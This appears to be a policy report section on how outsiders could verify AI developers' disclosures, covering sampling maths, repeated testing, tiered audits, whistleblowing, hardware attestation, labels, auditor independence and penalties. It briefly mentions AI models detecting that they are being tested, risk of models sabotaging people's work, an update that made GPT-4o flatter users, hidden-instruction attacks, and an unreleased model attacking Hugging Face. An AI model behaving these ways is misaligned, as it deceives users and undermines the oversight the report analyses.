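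Developers can also respond by changing only the description. Shen and colleagues expect some to list thousands of data sources without indicating which matter, or to relabel and reprocess sensitive data and keep using it. Unlike Chile's food law, most AI disclosure rules also set no limit for companies to get under. A developer can comply by publishing a bad result without changing the model.

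## How AI disclosures could be checked

Outsiders can check some of an AI developer's claims with only an ordinary account. To check others, they would need access to the developer's training data, records or staff, which few developers have allowed. Closer checks are possible, but most are at an early stage, and the companies being examined would usually choose and pay the examiners.

### What it takes to check a claim

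Shen and colleagues work out what someone would need to confirm different statements about training data. The first five rows of the table draw on their analysis, and the last four extend it to test results, safeguards and promises.

| Claim | What a checker would need | What the checker could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer licensed all its data | The data and the contracts, or complaints from owners | Data whose owners never found out |
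| A particular book isn't in the data | A search of the whole data set | Reworded or translated copies |
| The developer cleaned the data | The code that did the cleaning | Problems the code wasn't looking for |
| The data didn't include the test questions | The data, or signs that the model has memorised the test | Reworded questions |
| The developer paid its data workers fairly | Pay records, or complaints from workers | Workers who are afraid to complain |
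| The model scored 80% on a test | The questions, the settings and the same version of the model | Poor results outside the test |
| The safeguards block 99% of harmful requests | The product as customers get it, and many kinds of attack | Attacks nobody has thought of |
| The developer will publish a risk report before each release | The dates of the report and the release | A report with nothing useful in it |
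| Staff watch internal tests at all times | Logs, interviews or a tip from an employee | Missing or altered logs |

Confirming that a developer used the data it lists is easier than confirming that the list is complete. Checkers can test a listed source by comparing how well the model predicts text from that source with how well it predicts text it never trained on, but to find an omitted source they first have to guess what it is.

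Even inspecting the training data may not be enough to check a developer's disclosure. A US district court has allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use of their work. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact phrases would miss paraphrases, translations and even copies with typing errors.

### How many claims to check

Nobody has to check all 319 pages of a system card to find out whether the developer was careless. If a share q of the claims is false and a checker picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is:

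1 − (1 − q)^n

If one claim in ten is false, checking 22 claims gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim. If one in a hundred is false, the same chance requires checking 230.

This assumes that the checker recognises every false claim in the sample. Lalaine, the automatic auditor of iPhone apps, found about 61% of the mismatches that students found by hand. A checker who caught the same share of false AI claims would need to check 37 claims instead of 22. Even if all 22 claims are true, up to 13% of the claims in the whole document could still be false, at 95% confidence.

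The checker must also be able to check every claim selected for the sample. Outsiders will be tempted to replace claims about training data and internal oversight with claims about test scores, because tests are easier to repeat. If most of the false claims are about internal oversight, a sample chosen this way will miss most of them, however large it is.

### Comparing documents

Software can cheaply compare a developer's documents with each other, as Mamirov and colleagues' automatic scoring suggests. A similar program could flag a system card that leaves out a test the company had promised, or gives a different score from the one in the launch announcement. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's promises by hand with what the company published.

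The standard file that Wasi and colleagues propose would make such comparisons easier. Developers would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness, one that compares groups of people, and the energy the model uses on a stated task and type of hardware. If a developer had trained a small model to imitate a larger one, the file would have to link to the larger model's file. Software could immediately find an empty field or a broken link, but it couldn't tell whether the fairness scores were real.

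As with privacy labels and privacy policies, this method misses any error that the developer repeats. If an AI company makes a mistake in a table of test results, it will probably copy the mistake into the system card, the blog post and the filing to the regulator.

### Repeating the tests

An outsider who repeats a developer's test can catch a score that doesn't apply to the released product, as Epoch AI did with o3. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, though, testers who rely on public access face strict limits on how many questions they can send, and developers sometimes update a model during a test. When their servers are busy, some providers switch to a weaker version without telling anyone. A tool called stampr-AI looks for such changes by comparing a model's typical answers, its "fingerprint", over time.

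Testers also have trouble keeping their questions secret. Even the questions in a private test have to pass through the developer's servers, and developers often refuse to guarantee that they won't train on them.

Rare failures require a very large number of tests. Suppose a developer says its chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To support the claim at 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less when p is one in 10,000, so:

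n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

The tester therefore needs about 30,000 answers with no failures. If one answer fails, the number rises to about 47,000. People would need 500 hours to judge 30,000 answers at a minute each. An automatic grader would be much faster, but if it missed half the failures, the tester would need 60,000 answers.

The questions also have to resemble what people ask. And one in 10,000 isn't necessarily reassuring, since a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would give dangerous advice 10,000 times a day.

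A test that is too small can easily appear to confirm a wrong figure. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is that it resists 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks. If that were right, someone who tried 1,000 attacks would expect about two to succeed, and anything from zero to five would be unsurprising. But a model that failed twice as often would also give a result in that range about three-quarters of the time.

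Some safeguards operate across a whole service, such as a system that detects when someone splits a harmful request between several accounts. To test these, outsiders have to use ordinary accounts and behave like attackers, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "safe harbors", legal protections for researchers who do this in good faith. Public testing would not reveal what a company does with models it hasn't released, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face.

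### Audits with inside access

Third-party auditors can look at things the public can't. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for such audits. It describes four levels:

| Level | What the auditors get | What they can catch | What they can't rule out | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between policies and documents | Deliberate concealment, and systems they don't know about | $300,000 to $600,000 |
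| 2: moderate | Months with partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | Selective reporting of good results, and rules that staff ignore | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Years with full access to models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
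| 4: very high | Continuous access, logs that reveal tampering, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers describe these costs as very uncertain. They thought level 1 was already possible, level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. Many of them work for organisations that test AI or would sell audits, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also say openly what each level would miss.

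Outside checks of AI disclosures have been modest so far. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that two of its models would sabotage people's work. METR had seen an unredacted version of one of the safety documents, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. As of January 2026, the deepest such reviews involved only limited internal documents and a single staff interview.

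An accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the company. Developers have many models at once, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, and may offer auditors the best-behaved one. They can also change a model's instructions, tools or filters after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that a certificate state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. Under such a rule, the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users could have triggered a new review, but only if OpenAI had recognised the change as important.

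### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that an auditor wouldn't think to ask about, such as a warning that managers ignored. They need a safe way to report what they know and protection from being fired for it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting violations of the AI Act.

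Money could encourage more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar rewards for anyone who reveals that an AI company is hiding computing power from its auditors.

Whistleblowing is one of the few ways to catch deliberate concealment without constant inspections, and it costs little until somebody earns a reward. But nobody can schedule it, and a lack of tips doesn't show that a company is honest, because its staff may be afraid or unaware of the problem. A tip can also be mistaken, so someone with access to the company's records still has to confirm it.

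### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Several disputes over test scores arose because the developer had tested a different version from the one it released. In principle, hardware can prove which model took a test:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model, a short code calculated from all its files. Changing any file changes the code.
2. The test runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into.
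3. The processor signs a record containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the score.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the released model.

With such a record, anyone could have seen that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard wasn't the one people could download. The enclave also hides the model's files from the tester and the test questions from the developer. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

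A zero-knowledge proof would also let a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the model, using mathematics instead of sealed hardware. Nobody would have to trust the chip maker, but producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the test. Shen and colleagues list cryptographic checks on training data as a subject for further research.

A signed score can still be misleading. The model may have memorised the answers or detected that it was being tested, and the test may not resemble anything customers do with the model. The hash also has to cover the instructions and filters around the model, or the developer can change them without changing the hash.

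### Labels that show how much someone has checked

Most readers will never see a signed record or an audit report, but a label can tell them what kind of checking took place. Singapore has done this for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and door locks, since 2020. Its cybersecurity label has four levels:

- Level 1: the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password.
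- Level 2: the maker also declares that it considered security throughout the device's design.
- Level 3: an approved laboratory also examines the device's software for known weaknesses.
- Level 4: the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

The label is voluntary for most devices but mandatory for home Wi-Fi routers. A small company can start with a declaration and pay for laboratory tests later if customers want them. Buyers can see that a level 4 camera has been checked much more thoroughly than a level 1 camera, whereas a thoroughly checked app has the same kind of privacy label as an unchecked one.

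An AI label would probably need a verification level for each claim instead of one for the whole product. A developer's test scores might come from an outside laboratory while its statements about training data are self-reported. A single high grade would encourage people to trust both, just as many iPhone users assumed that Apple had verified privacy labels.

The US Cyber Trust Mark shows that a label also needs a stable organisation to run it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved this voluntary mark in March 2024 for connected devices that pass tests in accredited laboratories. It chose UL Solutions, a large testing company, to lead the program, but in 2025 it began investigating the company's ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew that December, before any product carried the mark.

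### Who audits, and who pays

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

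In December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before the standards they are supposed to apply exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

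Under the accord, these auditors assess whether a company's internal controls work and report to its own board. They won't necessarily check what the company tells the public, and none of the commitments with a deadline requires publishing the findings. Still, an auditor who examines a company's oversight of internal tests would see much of the evidence needed to check its public claims about that oversight.

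The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or ask for a narrow review that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the risk is real. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also keep careful auditors from losing business to careless ones.

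Outside assessors have difficulty staying independent of AI developers because the field is so small. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and one of its lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that an Anthropic employee left to join METR. METR says that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Neither connection shows that METR's findings were biased. Excluding everyone with such connections would leave few people who understand the models, since *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI.

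How auditors earn their money may be a bigger problem than whom they know. The companies they audit would be their customers, as European carmakers were for the laboratories that tested their cars. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is a common warning sign. An audit firm that worked only for the six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each.

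*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers, business customers or a fund run by a regulator could pay for audits instead, perhaps with money from a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an audit understates the risk. However, there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work, so the paper doesn't recommend one. It does recommend a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

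Governments could do the audits themselves, but they can also be secretive or come under political pressure. The Commerce Department has an independent center that tests AI models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, but Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish it. In September a group of advocates asked President Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, the public can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

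### What a false claim costs

Checks deter companies only if a false claim costs them something. On average, misreporting pays unless:

penalty > gain / chance of detection

If a false claim would raise a company's revenue by 10% and had a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed 0.10 / 0.05 = 2 times the company's revenue to deter it. The 5% is illustrative, because nobody knows how often outsiders catch false AI claims. The 10% is close to the extra advertising revenue that Kesler and colleagues estimated for undeclared advertising IDs on iPhones.

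Current penalties are far smaller. The EU can fine a large developer up to 3% of its revenue, which wouldn't cancel out a 10% gain even if detection were certain. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, while a 10% gain for a company with $500 million in revenue is $50 million. Companies have other reasons to be honest, such as the risk of losing customers, and most false claims probably raise revenue by much less than 10%. But courts are unlikely to fine a company twice its revenue, so better detection is more realistic. If the chance of detection rose to 50%, a penalty of 20% of revenue would cancel out a 10% gain.

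Companies can also be liable under laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission used its general powers over deceptive advertising against Workado. It ordered the company to keep evidence for its accuracy claims, which makes them easier to check because the regulator can ask for the evidence instead of running its own test.

States have sued OpenAI over much broader statements. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, Tech Policy Press reported. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack concerns OpenAI's assurances about its internal tests. If the states win, developers will have to be more careful even with general claims about safety. But all these suits came after alleged harm, and a false claim that hasn't yet hurt anyone is much less likely to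 end up in court.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap for training data. Under California's unfair competition law, an author would have to show that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose that it used her book, not just because it used the book. Shen and colleagues explain that even then, she could get only a court order or her money back. She would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

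### Cost, secrecy and small firms

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, and a detailed account of how testers got past a biological safeguard could help someone else get past it. But companies already share secrets, with precautions, with financial auditors and potential buyers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar precautions, such as having auditors work on the company's premises and showing the most sensitive material to only a few of them. The full report would go to the board, with a summary for the public.

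Secrecy limits how much readers can learn from that summary. They need to know at least which systems the auditors examined, what the company refused to show the auditors, and who paid for the audit. Publishing these facts would not help anyone copy a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do.

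Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but half for one that earns $2 million. Wasi and colleagues warn that expensive standards can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and suggest free tools to help small firms comply.

Exempting small firms completely would be a mistake, because some of them make the least reliable claims. But they don't need the same audit as OpenAI. A company that builds on another developer's model could rely on that developer's audit of the model and test only its own use. Workado could have run its detector on 400 pieces of ordinary writing, half by people and half by AI. That would have measured its accuracy to within about five percentage points, which is enough to tell 53% from 98%.
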